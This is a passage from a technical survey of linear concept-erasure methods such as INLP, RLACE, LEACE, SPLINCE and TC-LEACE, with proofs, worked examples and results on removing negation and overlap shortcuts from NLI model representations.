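They proved this for linear regression. The best weights for predicting c are Σ⁻¹ Cov(z, c), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the representation z, but the best direction to remove is Cov(z, c). The weights include Σ⁻¹ because a good predictor also uses numbers that carry no information about the cue if they help cancel noise in the numbers that do. In the example, the first number alone carries no information about negation, and the probe gives it a weight of −1 only to subtract the conflict from the second number. Removing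 the probe's direction therefore alters the first number unnecessarily and leaves part of the cue in the second.

For some objectives, such as finding the direction of greatest covariance, the two directions are the same and the iterative procedure is optimal. Ravfogel and colleagues had no corresponding proof for classification. But in all their experiments, they found that removing a single direction was enough, while INLP needed to remove more.

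Their method, relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), trains a projection P against a probe with weights θ:

min over θ, max over P of the sum over all pairs of loss(cᵢ, θ · Pzᵢ).

The probe tries to make the loss small, and the projection, which may remove only k directions, tries to make it large. The set of such projections is awkward to optimise over because a mixture of two projections is generally not a projection. RLACE therefore also allows the mixtures during training. These are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum, a set called the Fantope. The algorithm alternates between two kinds of updates:

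1. Hold P fixed and take several gradient steps that lower the probe's loss.
2. Hold θ fixed and take several gradient steps on P that raise the loss. After each step, return P to the permitted set by shifting its eigenvalues by a common amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1.
3. After the last round, decompose P and turn it into a proper projection that removes exactly k directions.

Ravfogel and colleagues recommended the smallest k that maximises the loss. They tested the method on BERT's last-layer representations of the biographies, after compressing each one to 300 numbers, and refitted the classifier for the main task, predicting a person's profession.

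| Eraser | Gender probe accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| Always guessing the most common value | 53.5% | 30.0% |

The comparison shows that INLP's choice of directions caused the damage, since gender could be removed without a large loss of accuracy. The comparison used a frozen BERT that had not been trained to predict professions. In a BERT fine-tuned for that task, even 100 rounds of INLP lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

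*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes a broader method for editing representations that can handle several concepts and task features together. For a single concept and a fixed-rank projection, the method's objective reduces to the RLACE objective.

### When linear erasure is complete

INLP and RLACE are both tested by training probes. *LEACE* replaced this test with a condition on averages. It also defined linear guardedness exactly, as the requirement that no linear predictor have a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. The usual losses for training linear classifiers are convex, including cross-entropy and the hinge loss of support vector machines. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) uses a looser definition that permits a small advantage over the constant predictor, measured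 by cross-entropy.

For a binary cue, linear guardedness holds exactly when m₁ = m₀. One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, according to which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Let both groups have the mean m, and let a linear predictor give each pair the score s = w · z + b. The average score in both groups is then s̄ = w · m + b. Jensen's inequality gives

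expected loss ≥ p loss(s̄, 1) + (1 − p) loss(s̄, 0).

The right-hand side is the loss of a predictor that gives every pair the score s̄. So for any linear predictor, some constant predictor has a loss at least as low.

For the other half, suppose the means differ. The constant predictor with the lowest cross-entropy assigns the cue a probability of p, and the gradient of its loss with respect to w is −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀). Since this gradient is not zero, moving w a small step in the direction of m₁ − m₀ gives a lower loss than any constant predictor. By the formula in the discussion of SAL, the means are equal exactly when the covariance between z and c is zero.

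Mean projection therefore achieves complete linear erasure, as does SAL if it removes every direction with nonzero covariance. It also follows that, with centred data and a binary cue, the one direction RLACE searches for by gradient descent is the difference of the means, which one can compute directly.

The guarantee covers convex losses, so it does not extend to accuracy. Suppose 99 of 100 pairs with the cue lie at 1 on a line and the last one lies at −99, while all 100 pairs without the cue lie at 0. Both means are 0, so a probe trained with cross-entropy learns nothing. But a threshold at 0.5 separates the groups with a single error. Haghighatkhah and colleagues raised this outlier problem and proposed a variant that replaces the mean with a kind of median, although computing this median exactly takes too long in high dimensions. In their experiments, the ordinary mean worked well.

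After complete linear erasure, the NLI classifier's average contradiction score is the same for pairs with and without a negation word. The share of pairs it labels as contradictions may still differ, because that share depends on how often the contradiction score is higher than the scores for the other labels.

### LEACE: the smallest sufficient change

Many linear maps make the group means equal. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) is the one that changes the representations least. Among all maps of the form Pz + b, it solves

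minimise E‖Pz + b − z‖² subject to Cov(Pz + b, c) = 0.

The solution is

z′ = z − W⁺ Π W (z − m),

where m is the average representation. One can read the formula as three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract m and multiply by W, the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ. The resulting numbers are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. Project. Π picks out the part of the whitened representation that lies along its covariance with the cue.
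3. Unwhiten. W⁺ reverses the whitening, and the formula subtracts the result from the original representation.

The solution also minimises the change under every other squared distance defined by an inner product, so weighting the 768 numbers differently does not change the solution.

For a binary cue, the formula simplifies to

z′ = z − [u · (z − m) / (u · d)] d, with d = m₁ − m₀ and u = Σ⁻¹d.

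Here u is the direction of the best linear-regression probe. LEACE uses the probe to measure how far to move a representation, and moves it along the difference between the means. INLP uses the probe for both the distance and the direction.

In the example, u is proportional to (−1, 1) and d points straight up. LEACE moves the conflicting pairs to (1, 1) and the others to (−1, −1). This puts them on the same diagonal as one round of INLP does, but LEACE moves them vertically, so the negation word becomes undetectable. The mean squared distance moved is 1, compared with 2 for mean projection. Mean projection sets the second number to zero for all pairs, while LEACE keeps the part that the first number can predict.

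The size of the change matters most when the rest of the network was trained on the original representations. *LEACE* tested this by erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb, at every layer of several language models. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the average number of bits needed to predict each byte of text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. Both erasers removed the same linear information, so the difference in their results comes from damage SAL did to other information.

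This advantage disappears for a binary cue if one refits a linear classifier without penalising large weights. Mean projection and LEACE discard the same direction d, so any linear rule for one set of altered representations has an equivalent for the other. In the example, the refitted classifier can separate (1, 0) from (−1, 0) just as well as it can separate (1, 1) from (−1, −1).

*LEACE* also derives a version for when the cue label is available for every new input. For a binary cue, it shifts each group by a constant so that the group's mean matches the overall mean. Labeling every input is usually impractical for a concept such as gender, but a program can compute the NLI cues for any sentence pair.

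### The erasers compared

| Eraser | What one fits | Directions removed for a binary cue | Guarantee on the fitting data |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | A series of probes | One per round, often dozens | None after a fixed number of rounds; otherwise only that the last probe failed |
| Mean projection | Two group means | 1 | Complete linear erasure |
| SAL | Covariance between representations and cue | 1, if the data is centred | Complete linear erasure if k covers every direction with nonzero covariance |
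| RLACE | A projection and a probe, by gradient descent | k, chosen in advance; 1 was enough in the published tests | Complete linear erasure only if training finds the optimum |
| LEACE | Means, covariance with the cue and covariance among the representation's numbers | 1 | Complete linear erasure with the smallest mean squared change |

These guarantees are exact only for the data used to fit the eraser. On new pairs from the same source, the means will be nearly equal if the fitting sample was large enough. There is no guarantee for a different source, so an eraser fitted to MultiNLI may leave the cue detectable in HANS or SNLI.

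A guarantee for the whole dataset does not extend to parts of it. Pairs with and without negation words can have the same mean representation overall but different means among the contradictions. *Null It Out* therefore proposes a variant of INLP that trains each probe only on examples with one randomly chosen main-task label. For NLI, one round might use only contradictions and the next only entailments. This variant is closer to what worst-group accuracy measures, but it requires inference labels as well as cue labels.

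### Labelling negation and overlap

The search for listed negation words should match whole words, since "know" contains "no". The labels take almost no effort to produce, so one can fit the eraser to the whole MultiNLI training set.

Overlap is harder to label because it is a matter of degree. The table shows the labels for some hypotheses about the premise "The president advised the doctor on Monday". The negation labels are based on the four negation words of Sagawa and colleagues, which do not include "not". The overlap labels are based on counting repeated words separately.

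| Hypothesis | Negation | Full overlap | Share of words in the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor advised the president | 0 | 1 | 5/5 |
| The doctor received advice | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| The doctor has never received advice | 1 | 0 | 2/6 |
| The president did not advise the doctor | 0 | 0 | 4/7 |

A program that treats "advise" and "advised" as the same word would raise the overlap in the last row to 5/7.

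The simplest way to get a binary label for overlap is to set a threshold. Requiring full overlap fits the shortcut that HANS tests, but McCoy and colleagues counted only 2,419 such training pairs. The estimate of m₁ then depends on few examples, and the group without the cue contains everything from almost complete overlap to none. A lower threshold puts more pairs in the group with the cue, but it mixes full overlap, where the bias toward entailment is strongest, with cases where the bias is weak.

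The label can also be the share itself. The formula for LEACE stays the same, and LEACE then guarantees that no linear regression predicts the share with lower squared error than always predicting the average share. A classifier might still detect full overlap. For example, the representations might have the same mean at 0% and 100% overlap but a different one in between, or there might be too few pairs with full overlap to affect the covariance much.

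A third option is to divide the share into bands and treat them as separate groups. Complete erasure then makes the means of all bands equal, and it removes at most one direction fewer than the number of bands. The seven bands that Rajaee and colleagues used would require removing up to six directions, a small part of the 768. LEACE can also remove both cues at once if it is given a list with one label for negation and one for overlap.

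One cannot fit an overlap eraser to HANS alone, because all of its pairs have full overlap, leaving no second group for comparison. The full overlap also limits what erasure can achieve on HANS with a fixed classifier. Mean projection and LEACE move every pair along the same line d. If they move all HANS pairs by about the same amount, every pair's entailment score falls by about the same amount, which is much like raising the threshold for answering "entailment". Unless the model already scored entailments and non-entailments differently, this improves accuracy on non-entailments only by risking errors on entailments.

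### The layer and the classifier

For NLI, the natural place for the eraser is directly before the final linear classifier, because any nonlinear layers after the eraser could still recover the cue. *Null It Out* reports that after INLP reduced a linear probe's accuracy on the word vectors to chance, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy. Some BERT implementations apply another nonlinear layer to the [CLS] vector before the classifier, so in those models the eraser belongs after that layer.

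The cue can also be erased at earlier layers, but this requires more care. Changing one layer's output changes the input to every later layer, so erasers fitted separately to each layer of the original network may fail when used together. *LEACE* instead fits them in order from the first layer to the last, fitting each eraser to the representations produced after the cue has been erased from all previous layers.

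Most of these studies refit the classifier after erasure. *Null It Out* freezes the rest of the network and retrains only the last layer, and Ravfogel and colleagues did the same in the biographies experiment. Shao and colleagues found that the original classifier often no longer worked on the projected representations. For cases where retraining is impossible, they tried a partial erasure, λPz + (1 − λ)z, with λ between 0 and 1. This does less damage, but for any λ below 1 the group means still differ and a probe can find the cue.

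Refitting can also bring back some of the dependence that erasure removed. For the biographies, *LEACE* reports a profession accuracy of 79.3% without erasure, 77.3% with it and 78.1% after refitting. It measured bias as the gap between how often the classifier recognised the profession of men and of women in the same profession. The typical gap was 0.198 without erasure, 0.084 with it and 0.158 after refitting. The gap may have grown again because the eraser had made the mean representations of men and women equal over the whole dataset but not within each profession, and the new classifier could use the remaining differences. An NLI classifier refitted after erasing negation could likewise use differences that remain within each label.

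## What theory says erasure costs when cue and label are correlated

In the last section's example, negation words were independent of conflicts in meaning, so an eraser could delete one and keep the other. In NLI data the two are correlated, so complete linear erasure does some damage that better algorithms cannot avoid, because it follows from requiring that no linear classifier can predict the cue.

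### A two-feature example

An invented example, which comes from none of the papers discussed here, gives an idea of the cost. Each sentence pair has a label y, which is +1 for a contradiction and −1 otherwise, and a cue value c, which is +1 if the hypothesis has a negation word and −1 otherwise. Both values of y and c are equally common, and label and cue agree in 80% of the pairs. The representation consists of two numbers,

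z₁ = y + noise, z₂ = c + noise,

where the noise is normally distributed and independent for each number. An ideal eraser would delete z₂ and keep z₁.

Mean projection, SAL and LEACE do not do this. The product of y and c averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the covariance of the representation with the cue is (0.6, 1), and the erasers remove this slanted direction. Apart from its scale, only one linear score is left:

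s = z₁ − 0.6 z₂.

After erasure, s averages 0.4 for contradictions with a negation word and 1.6 for those without one. For other pairs, it averages −1.6 with a negation word and −0.4 without. Of the pairs with a negation word, 80% are contradictions and 20% are not, so s averages zero across them. It also averages zero across the pairs without one, so the cue is linearly undetectable. But among both contradictions and other pairs, a negation word lowers the average of s by 1.2, so a classifier that uses s treats the word as evidence against a contradiction.

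The table gives accuracy at two noise levels, stated as standard deviations. The unerased classifier is a linear discriminant fitted to both numbers.

| Noise on z₁ and z₂ | Classifier | Majority groups | Minority groups | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | No erasure | 98.9% | 94.9% | 98.1% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Complete erasure | 75.4% | 99.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | z₁ alone | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
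| 1.0 and 0.2 | No erasure | 96.8% | 54.6% | 88.4% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | Complete erasure | 65.4% | 94.4% | 71.2% |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | z₁ alone | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

With equal noise, the unerased classifier relies little on the cue, and erasure lowers worst-group accuracy from 94.9% to 75.4%. With a noisy z₁ and a clear z₂, the unerased classifier relies heavily on negation, and erasure raises worst-group accuracy from 54.6% to 65.4%. Erasure makes the majority groups the worst groups in both cases, so an experiment that reported only minority-group accuracy would make erasure look like a success in both.

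Erasure does more harm when label and cue are more strongly correlated. With equal noise, worst-group accuracy after erasure is 94% if label and cue agree in 60% of pairs, 87% if they agree in 70%, and 62% if they agree in 90%.

### Why a probe uses task features

Kumar and colleagues studied an earlier step, the training of the probe that INLP uses to find the cue. They chose conditions that should make it easy for the probe to ignore the task:

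1. The network is frozen, and its representation is disentangled. Some of its numbers are task features, and the others are concept features, which change when the concept changes.
2. The concept features alone allow a linear classifier to predict the concept without error.
3. The task features also predict the concept, but only for the points closest to the boundary of a clean probe, which uses the concept features alone.

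They proved that a max-margin probe, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two groups, still gives the task features some weight, even though this doesn't improve its accuracy. The proof starts from the clean probe and tilts it slightly towards the task features. Those features classify the points closest to the boundary correctly, so the tilt moves the boundary away from them. The boundary may move closer to other points, but those were farther away to begin with, so the tilted probe has a wider gap.

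Four points are enough to illustrate the lemma. The first number is a task feature and the second is a concept feature.

| Pair | Position | After one round of INLP |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, negation word | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Not contradiction, no negation word | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Not contradiction, negation word | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Contradiction, no negation word | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

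A probe that uses only the second number detects the negation word perfectly, and the closest points are 1 away from its boundary. A probe with weights of (1, 1) is also perfect, but every point is 1.41 away from its boundary, so this is the max-margin probe. Removing its direction puts the first two kinds of pairs at the same position, although one is a contradiction and the other is not.

Kumar and colleagues' theorem on INLP generalises this result. If the first probe gives weight to both concept and task features, the projection mixes them, and no later projection can undo this. If the probe uses only task features, the projection damages the task features and leaves the concept intact. Each further round shortens the representations as long as its probe finds a new direction along which they vary, so enough rounds can reduce them all to zero. In the table, a second probe can still separate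 the last two kinds of pairs, and removing its direction moves all four kinds to (0, 0).

The lemma holds even when cue and label are uncorrelated over the whole dataset, as they are when the four kinds of pairs are equally common. The group means are then (0, 2) and (0, −2), so mean projection would remove exactly the second coordinate. The max-margin probe goes wrong because it depends on a few points near the boundary. Mean projection and LEACE use all the points, but a correlation in the data also tilts the direction they remove, as in the two-feature example.

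Stopping early can even be an advantage. Suppose INLP runs for one round on the two-feature example with a least-squares probe. With equal noise, the remaining score is about z₁ − 0.17 z₂, which gives 94.9% accuracy in the majority groups and 98.9% in the minority groups. With unequal noise, both accuracies are about 84%. Both results are much better than complete erasure. But the remaining score still predicts the cue, mostly because it predicts the label, so INLP's stopping rule requires another round, which removes everything that is left.

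Kumar and colleagues also proved the reverse of their lemma. Under similar conditions, a max-margin classifier for the main task uses the concept features, even if the task features alone would give perfect accuracy.

They extended the argument to adversarial removal, which trains additional layers so that the task classifier succeeds and a probe for the concept fails. In their illustration, two directions each reduce the probe to 50% accuracy while allowing perfect task accuracy. Training favors the direction that mixes in the concept because it separates the task labels more widely.

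### What the frozen, disentangled setting leaves out

The theorem shows that INLP damages task features, but not how badly. A representation of 768 numbers may encode the same information in several directions, so removing one may do little harm. In the biography experiments described earlier, 100 rounds of INLP clearly lowered the accuracy of a frozen BERT but barely changed that of a fine-tuned one.

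The assumption of disentangled features also suits negation poorly. Under Kumar and colleagues' definition, a feature belongs to a concept if changing the concept in the text changes the feature. But negation can determine the label, as in the earlier example of "Nobody is in a pool", so even a feature that tracked contradiction perfectly would count as a negation feature. The definition works better for a planted "!!", which doesn't affect the correct label.

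Finally, the lemma concerns max-margin probes. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if it trains long enough, but a probe that stops early or penalises large weights may reach a different one. The assumptions also leave out fine-tuning, which can change how the network encodes each feature before anyone fits an eraser.

### JSE: finding the cue and the task together

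An eraser can use the task labels to avoid removing task information. Joint subspace estimation (JSE), which Holstege and colleagues proposed in 2023, estimates separate directions for the cue and the task, and assumes that they are at right angles to each other. It trains two logistic regressions together:

minimise the sum over all pairs of loss(c, w_c · z + b_c) + loss(y, w_y · z + b_y), subject to w_c · w_y = 0.

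One pair of directions may not capture all the information, so JSE repeats the estimation in two nested loops:

1. The inner loop estimates a cue direction and a task direction, projects out the task direction and starts again with what remains. It stops when it finds no further task direction. The latest cue direction is then at right angles to all the task directions found so far.
2. The outer loop projects this cue direction out of the original representations and runs the inner loop again. It stops when it finds no further cue direction.

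Two statistical tests determine when to stop. A direction counts as a cue direction only if it predicts the cue better than always guessing the more common value does, and better than it predicts the label. The tests for a task direction swap the roles of cue and label. All of these tests compare cross-entropy losses, weighted over the four combinations of label and cue.

INLP tests only whether the cue is still predictable. In the two-feature example with equal noise, z₁ alone predicts the cue correctly for 79% of pairs, because it predicts the label and the label usually agrees with the cue. INLP would therefore remove z₁ after removing z₂. JSE keeps z₁ because it predicts the label correctly for 97.7% of pairs.

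With equal noise, the cue and task are symmetric in the example, so JSE finds the right directions. It removes z₂, and a classifier refitted to the result has 97.7% accuracy in every group. With unequal noise, JSE has to compromise to satisfy the constraint. Tilting the cue direction barely makes the cue harder to predict, because the cue is so easy to detect, while tilting the task direction towards z₂ makes the label easier to predict. JSE therefore tilts both by about 12 degrees. The refitted classifier has about 89% accuracy in the majority groups and 79% in the minority groups, which is better than complete erasure but worse than using z₁ alone.

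Holstege and colleagues compared JSE with INLP on artificial data with 20 dimensions, 2,000 examples and a correlation of 0.8 between cue and label. JSE found one cue direction and attributed the remaining difference between the groups to the task. INLP removed mixtures of cue and task in its first two rounds, leaving no task information. The comparison favoured JSE because the data satisfied JSE's assumption that the cue and task directions are orthogonal.

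Trained networks may not meet this assumption. Holstege and colleagues argued that it need not hold exactly, because a high-dimensional representation should have room for orthogonal cue and task directions that still carry most of the information about each. This is plausible but not guaranteed. JSE also does not guarantee linear guardedness, because its second test is designed to leave in any cue information that is more useful for predicting the label than the cue.

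### SPLINCE: preserving the covariance with the task

In 2025, Holstege and colleagues proposed a method that keeps the guarantee of complete linear erasure. They called it SPLINCE, short for simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation. An earlier version of the paper calls it SPLICE. The method imposes two constraints on the projection P:

P Cov(z, c) = 0 and P Cov(z, y) = Cov(z, y).

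The first constraint requires the kernel of P, the directions that the projection deletes, to include the covariance with the cue, which makes the cue linearly undetectable. The second requires the range, the directions that remain, to include the covariance with the label. Among all maps that satisfy both constraints, SPLINCE changes the representations least.

For a binary cue and a binary label, its closed form resembles that of LEACE:

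z′ = z − [u · (z − m) / (u · d)] d, with u = Σ⁻¹(d − κb).

As before, m is the average representation, Σ is its covariance matrix and d is the difference between the cue groups' means. The vector b is the covariance with the task label, and κ is the number that makes u · b = 0. LEACE uses u = Σ⁻¹d. Both methods move representations along d, but SPLINCE chooses how far to move each one so that the covariance with the label stays the same. This is impossible if b and d are parallel, because the same direction would have to be both deleted and preserved.

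In the two-feature example, all three methods leave only the score s = z₁ − 0.6 z₂, but they place it along different lines:

| Eraser | Altered representation, equal noise | Covariance with the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | (z₁, z₂) | (1, 0.6) |
| Mean projection | (0.74, −0.44) × s | (0.47, −0.28) |
| LEACE | (0.91, −0.15) × s | (0.58, −0.10) |
| SPLINCE | (1.56, 0.94) × s | (1, 0.6) |

SPLINCE preserves the covariance exactly, but a classifier refitted to its output has the same accuracy as before, 75.4% in the majority groups. SPLINCE preserves the covariance by magnifying s, which also magnifies the noise.

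This is an instance of a general theorem in the same paper. If two erasers P and Q have the same kernel, a linear classifier refitted without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions on both outputs. This is because two pairs that P maps to the same point differ only along directions that both erasers delete, so Q also maps them to a single point. An invertible linear map A therefore turns every Pz into Qz = APz. Weights w on Qz give the same scores as weights Aᵀw on Pz, so fitting either classifier minimises the same loss over the same set of possible scores.

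The range can still matter in three situations:

- If the refitted classifier penalises large weights, it matters how large the numbers are that carry the task information. In the example, producing s takes about half as much weight after SPLINCE as after LEACE or mean projection. With a single remaining score, this does not affect which pairs the classifier gets right. In 768 dimensions, it can change how the classifier weighs one direction against another.
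- If nobody refits the classifier, its old weights meet a different representation after each eraser.
- If nonlinear layers follow the eraser, the proof does not apply to them.

Holstege and colleagues reported that SPLINCE outperformed other erasers on benchmarks such as the biographies, with profession as the task and gender as the concept, and WinoBias, a set of sentences that tests whether models link pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. They also tested it on toxic comments. By their theorem, any systematic advantage over LEACE must come from one of the three situations above. For NLI, where refitting takes little compute, SPLINCE should matter mainly if the refitting uses a penalty.

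### Two goals that exclude each other

The example suggests that the problem is the goal of complete linear erasure, whichever eraser one chooses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved this for binary labels and cues. They distinguished two kinds of linear guardedness. Under global guardedness, the mean representation is the same with and without the cue over the whole dataset. Under within-label guardedness, it is the same among the examples of each label. They measured the association between cue and label by

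β = P(contradiction | cue) − P(contradiction | no cue),

written here for NLI. If β is not zero, a representation cannot satisfy both conditions and still have different means for the two labels.

The proof needs only averages. Take any linear score, and suppose that its mean depends on the label but not on the cue once the label is known. Let the mean be g₁ for contradictions and g₀ for other pairs. The mean over all pairs with a given cue value is then

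g₀ + P(contradiction | cue value) × (g₁ − g₀),

and the means for the two cue values differ by β(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, then g₁ = g₀, and the score's mean carries no information about the label. In the two-feature example, z₁ has means of 1 and −1 and β is 0.6, so the means for the two cue values differ by 1.2. Nothing is wrong with z₁, but global erasure does not allow it to remain as it is.

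A globally guarded score can therefore be informative about the label only if it depends on the cue within each label. If the distance D between the labels is the same with and without the cue, the score must shift by −βD when the cue is present. For s, D is 2 and the shift is −1.2, the difference between the averages of 0.4 and 1.6.

SPLINCE cannot avoid this conflict because it preserves the covariance with the label, and so must keep some dependence on the cue within at least one label. A similar conflict arises for nonlinear erasers that make the representation fully independent of the cue. He and colleagues proved that no informative score from such a representation can be independent of the cue within each label.

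The version of LEACE that uses the cue label of every new pair does not help much either. In the two-feature example, subtracting each cue group's mean turns z₂ into pure noise but changes z₁, which had no cue term, to y − 0.6c + noise. With equal noise, accuracy in the majority groups is 78.8%, barely above the 75.4% for the other complete erasers.

Another approach is to separate the concepts before erasing one. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* measures how much removing one concept interferes with another. It compares how well a probe predicts the task before and after LEACE removes the cue, relative to a constant guess in each case. Measured by squared error, LEACE removes about 49% of the linearly predictable task information in the two-feature example with equal noise. The paper's method trains a transformation to reduce this interference,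 then applies existing erasers. This raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 21.89 points at a similar level of concept leakage. The result from He and colleagues still applies to the representation that reaches a linear classifier, so this method cannot achieve both kinds of guardedness while β is not zero and the labels have different means.

### TC-LEACE: equal means within each label

He and colleagues concluded that the eraser should aim for within-label guardedness instead. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), uses the LEACE formula but computes the representations' covariance with the cue separately within each label, rather than over the whole dataset. For two labels, it removes at most two directions. Extending it to entailment, neutral and contradiction would remove up to three, but He and colleagues studied only binary labels.

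Fitting the eraser requires both cue and task labels, but it produces a single map that can be applied to new examples without either. *Null It Out* describes a variant of INLP with a similar aim, in which each probe is trained on examples with one task label, but TC-LEACE achieves that aim exactly on the fitting data.

In the two-feature example, within each label, z₁ is independent of the cue and z₂ covaries with it, so TC-LEACE removes exactly the z₂ direction. The refitted classifier uses z₁ alone and is right on 97.7% of pairs in every group when the noise is equal, and on 84.1% when it is unequal. A probe can still predict the cue from z₁, but only because z₁ predicts the label, which is correlated with the cue.

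Fitting ordinary LEACE to a balanced sample, in which cue and label are uncorrelated, gives the same result. The covariance with the cue is then (0, 1). Both methods require task labels and enough minority examples.

Within-label guardedness is the more suitable goal for a shortcut in NLI because the purpose is to stop negation from influencing the judgement more than the meaning justifies. There is no reason to hide that contradictions contain more negation words, since anyone who knows the correct label can infer this. Hiding it would make sense if the presence of a negation word were secret, but it is not.

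But equal means within a label do not guarantee equal accuracy, and neither do equal means over the whole dataset. TC-LEACE also does not distinguish shortcuts from real differences in meaning. If contradictions with negation words are more clear-cut than others, their representations may rightly lie further from the decision boundary, and TC-LEACE removes that difference.

### Tests on images

He and colleagues tested their results on images, not on NLI. Their main experiment used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. Of the 3,196 images with a pneumothorax, 1,253 showed a tube, compared with 170 of the others, which gives a β of about 0.77. Chest tubes are a known shortcut for such classifiers, as lexical cues are for NLI models.

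The table gives results for RAD-DINO, a frozen network trained on chest X-rays. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Measure | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
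| Advantage of pneumothoraces with a tube over those without, linear classifier | 0.063 | −0.194 | 0.033 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, linear probe | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of linear probe and neural network | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The third row shows how well the classifier distinguishes pneumothorax cases with and without a tube from images with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube. Before erasure, cases with a tube were easier to detect, as expected from a shortcut. After LEACE, they were much harder to detect than cases without a tube. The same reversal occurred in the two-feature example, where contradictions with a negation word became the difficult group. TC-LEACE roughly halved the original advantage without reversing it.

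TC-LEACE also reduced the loss of linear task performance from 0.176 to 0.042. Keeping part of the shortcut explains only some of this improvement, because TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on images without any tube. On those images, the linear classifier's AUROC was 0.886 before erasure, 0.808 after LEACE and 0.854 after TC-LEACE.

The neural network lost little with either eraser, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in nonlinear form. So did most of the information about tubes. A more flexible classifier applied after the eraser would therefore avoid much of this loss, but it could also use the cue again.

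In additional analyses, SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 for refitted linear classifiers, which agrees with the theorem about erasers with the same kernel. Compared with no erasure, subtracting each group's mean made tubes easier for a neural network to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the model.

They then tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces labelled for attributes such as smiling. They used four image models and treated one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept. Most associations between the attributes were weak, and so were the effects. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, where β averaged 0.226 in absolute value, TC-LEACE avoided about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons between examples with different concept values. It made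 little difference in the middle third. It was slightly worse than LEACE in the lowest third, where there is almost no association to preserve and TC-LEACE may remove two directions while LEACE removes one. Over all 85 pairs, the reduction in loss was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so He and colleagues' hypothesis failed on this dataset.

### What the results imply for MultiNLI

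He and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the cost of global erasure in advance. It assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal variance in all four groups. Suppose a linear classifier separates the labels equally well with and without the cue, with an AUROC of Φ(x), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. After global erasure, the AUROC for comparing contradictions that have the cue with other pairs that lack it should be

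Φ((1 − β) x).

The factor is 1 + β for the opposite comparison, between contradictions without the cue and other pairs with it. On CelebA, the estimated and measured losses differed by about 0.003 on average. On the chest X-rays, the loss predicted by the formula from comparisons across the two concept groups was 0.146, and the measured loss was 0.128.

The counts by Jacovi and colleagues imply a β of about 0.3 for negation and contradiction in MultiNLI, higher than in most of the CelebA pairs but much lower than for the chest tubes. If a linear NLI classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 within each cue group, the formula gives an AUROC of about 0.87 after erasure for contradictions with a negation word against non-contradictions without one. These make up only about a quarter of all comparisons, so the overall AUROC would fall by about 0.02. This rough estimate suggests that erasing negation from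 MultiNLI should do little harm on average, and that the harm should fall mainly on contradictions that contain negation words. In experiments that plant a cue that agrees with the label in 90% of pairs, β is 0.8 if cue and label are both balanced, and AUROC should fall much further.

Whether TC-LEACE could avoid this loss depends on the number of minority examples. In the chest X-rays, it had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from only about 100 images of a tube without a pneumothorax. Among patients without a pneumothorax, linear probes detected tubes slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE. MultiNLI has more minority examples for negation, with over 1,500 pairs in even the rarest group of the split by Sagawa and colleagues. For complete word overlap, it has only the 261 non-entailments that McCoy and colleagues counted, about half of which have negation in the premise.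 An estimate of the overlap direction among non-entailments would therefore be much less reliable and might partly reflect negation.

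## Experiments with planted cues

The effect of erasing a natural cue is hard to interpret. If accuracy falls after erasing negation, the eraser may have removed other information the model needs, or the task may have required the negation words themselves. The correlation between negation and contradiction also depends on what the crowd workers happened to write. Some researchers therefore plant their own cue, such as "!!" at the end of certain hypotheses. They can give it any correlation with the label by choosing which pairs receive it. The correct label never depends on the cue, since "Fun for only children" contradicts "Fun for adults and children" with or without the exclamation marks.

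### Erasing "!!" from BERT

Holstege and colleagues used this design in 2023 to compare JSE, which estimates cue and task directions together, with four other methods. They took the idea of the marker from Joshi, Pan and He, and preferred it to negation because they doubted that the link between negation words and contradiction is really spurious. The experiment had five steps:

1. They drew samples from MultiNLI in which half of the pairs were contradictions, with 50,000 pairs for training and 5,000 each for validation and testing.
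2. They added "!!" so that cue and label agreed in a chosen share of the training pairs, from 50% to 90%. They agree if a contradiction has the marker or another pair lacks it. In the test set, the agreement was always 50%, so the marker was no help there.
3. They fine-tuned the smaller standard version of BERT to predict whether a pair was a contradiction.
4. They compressed the last-layer [CLS] vector from 768 numbers to 100 by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance.
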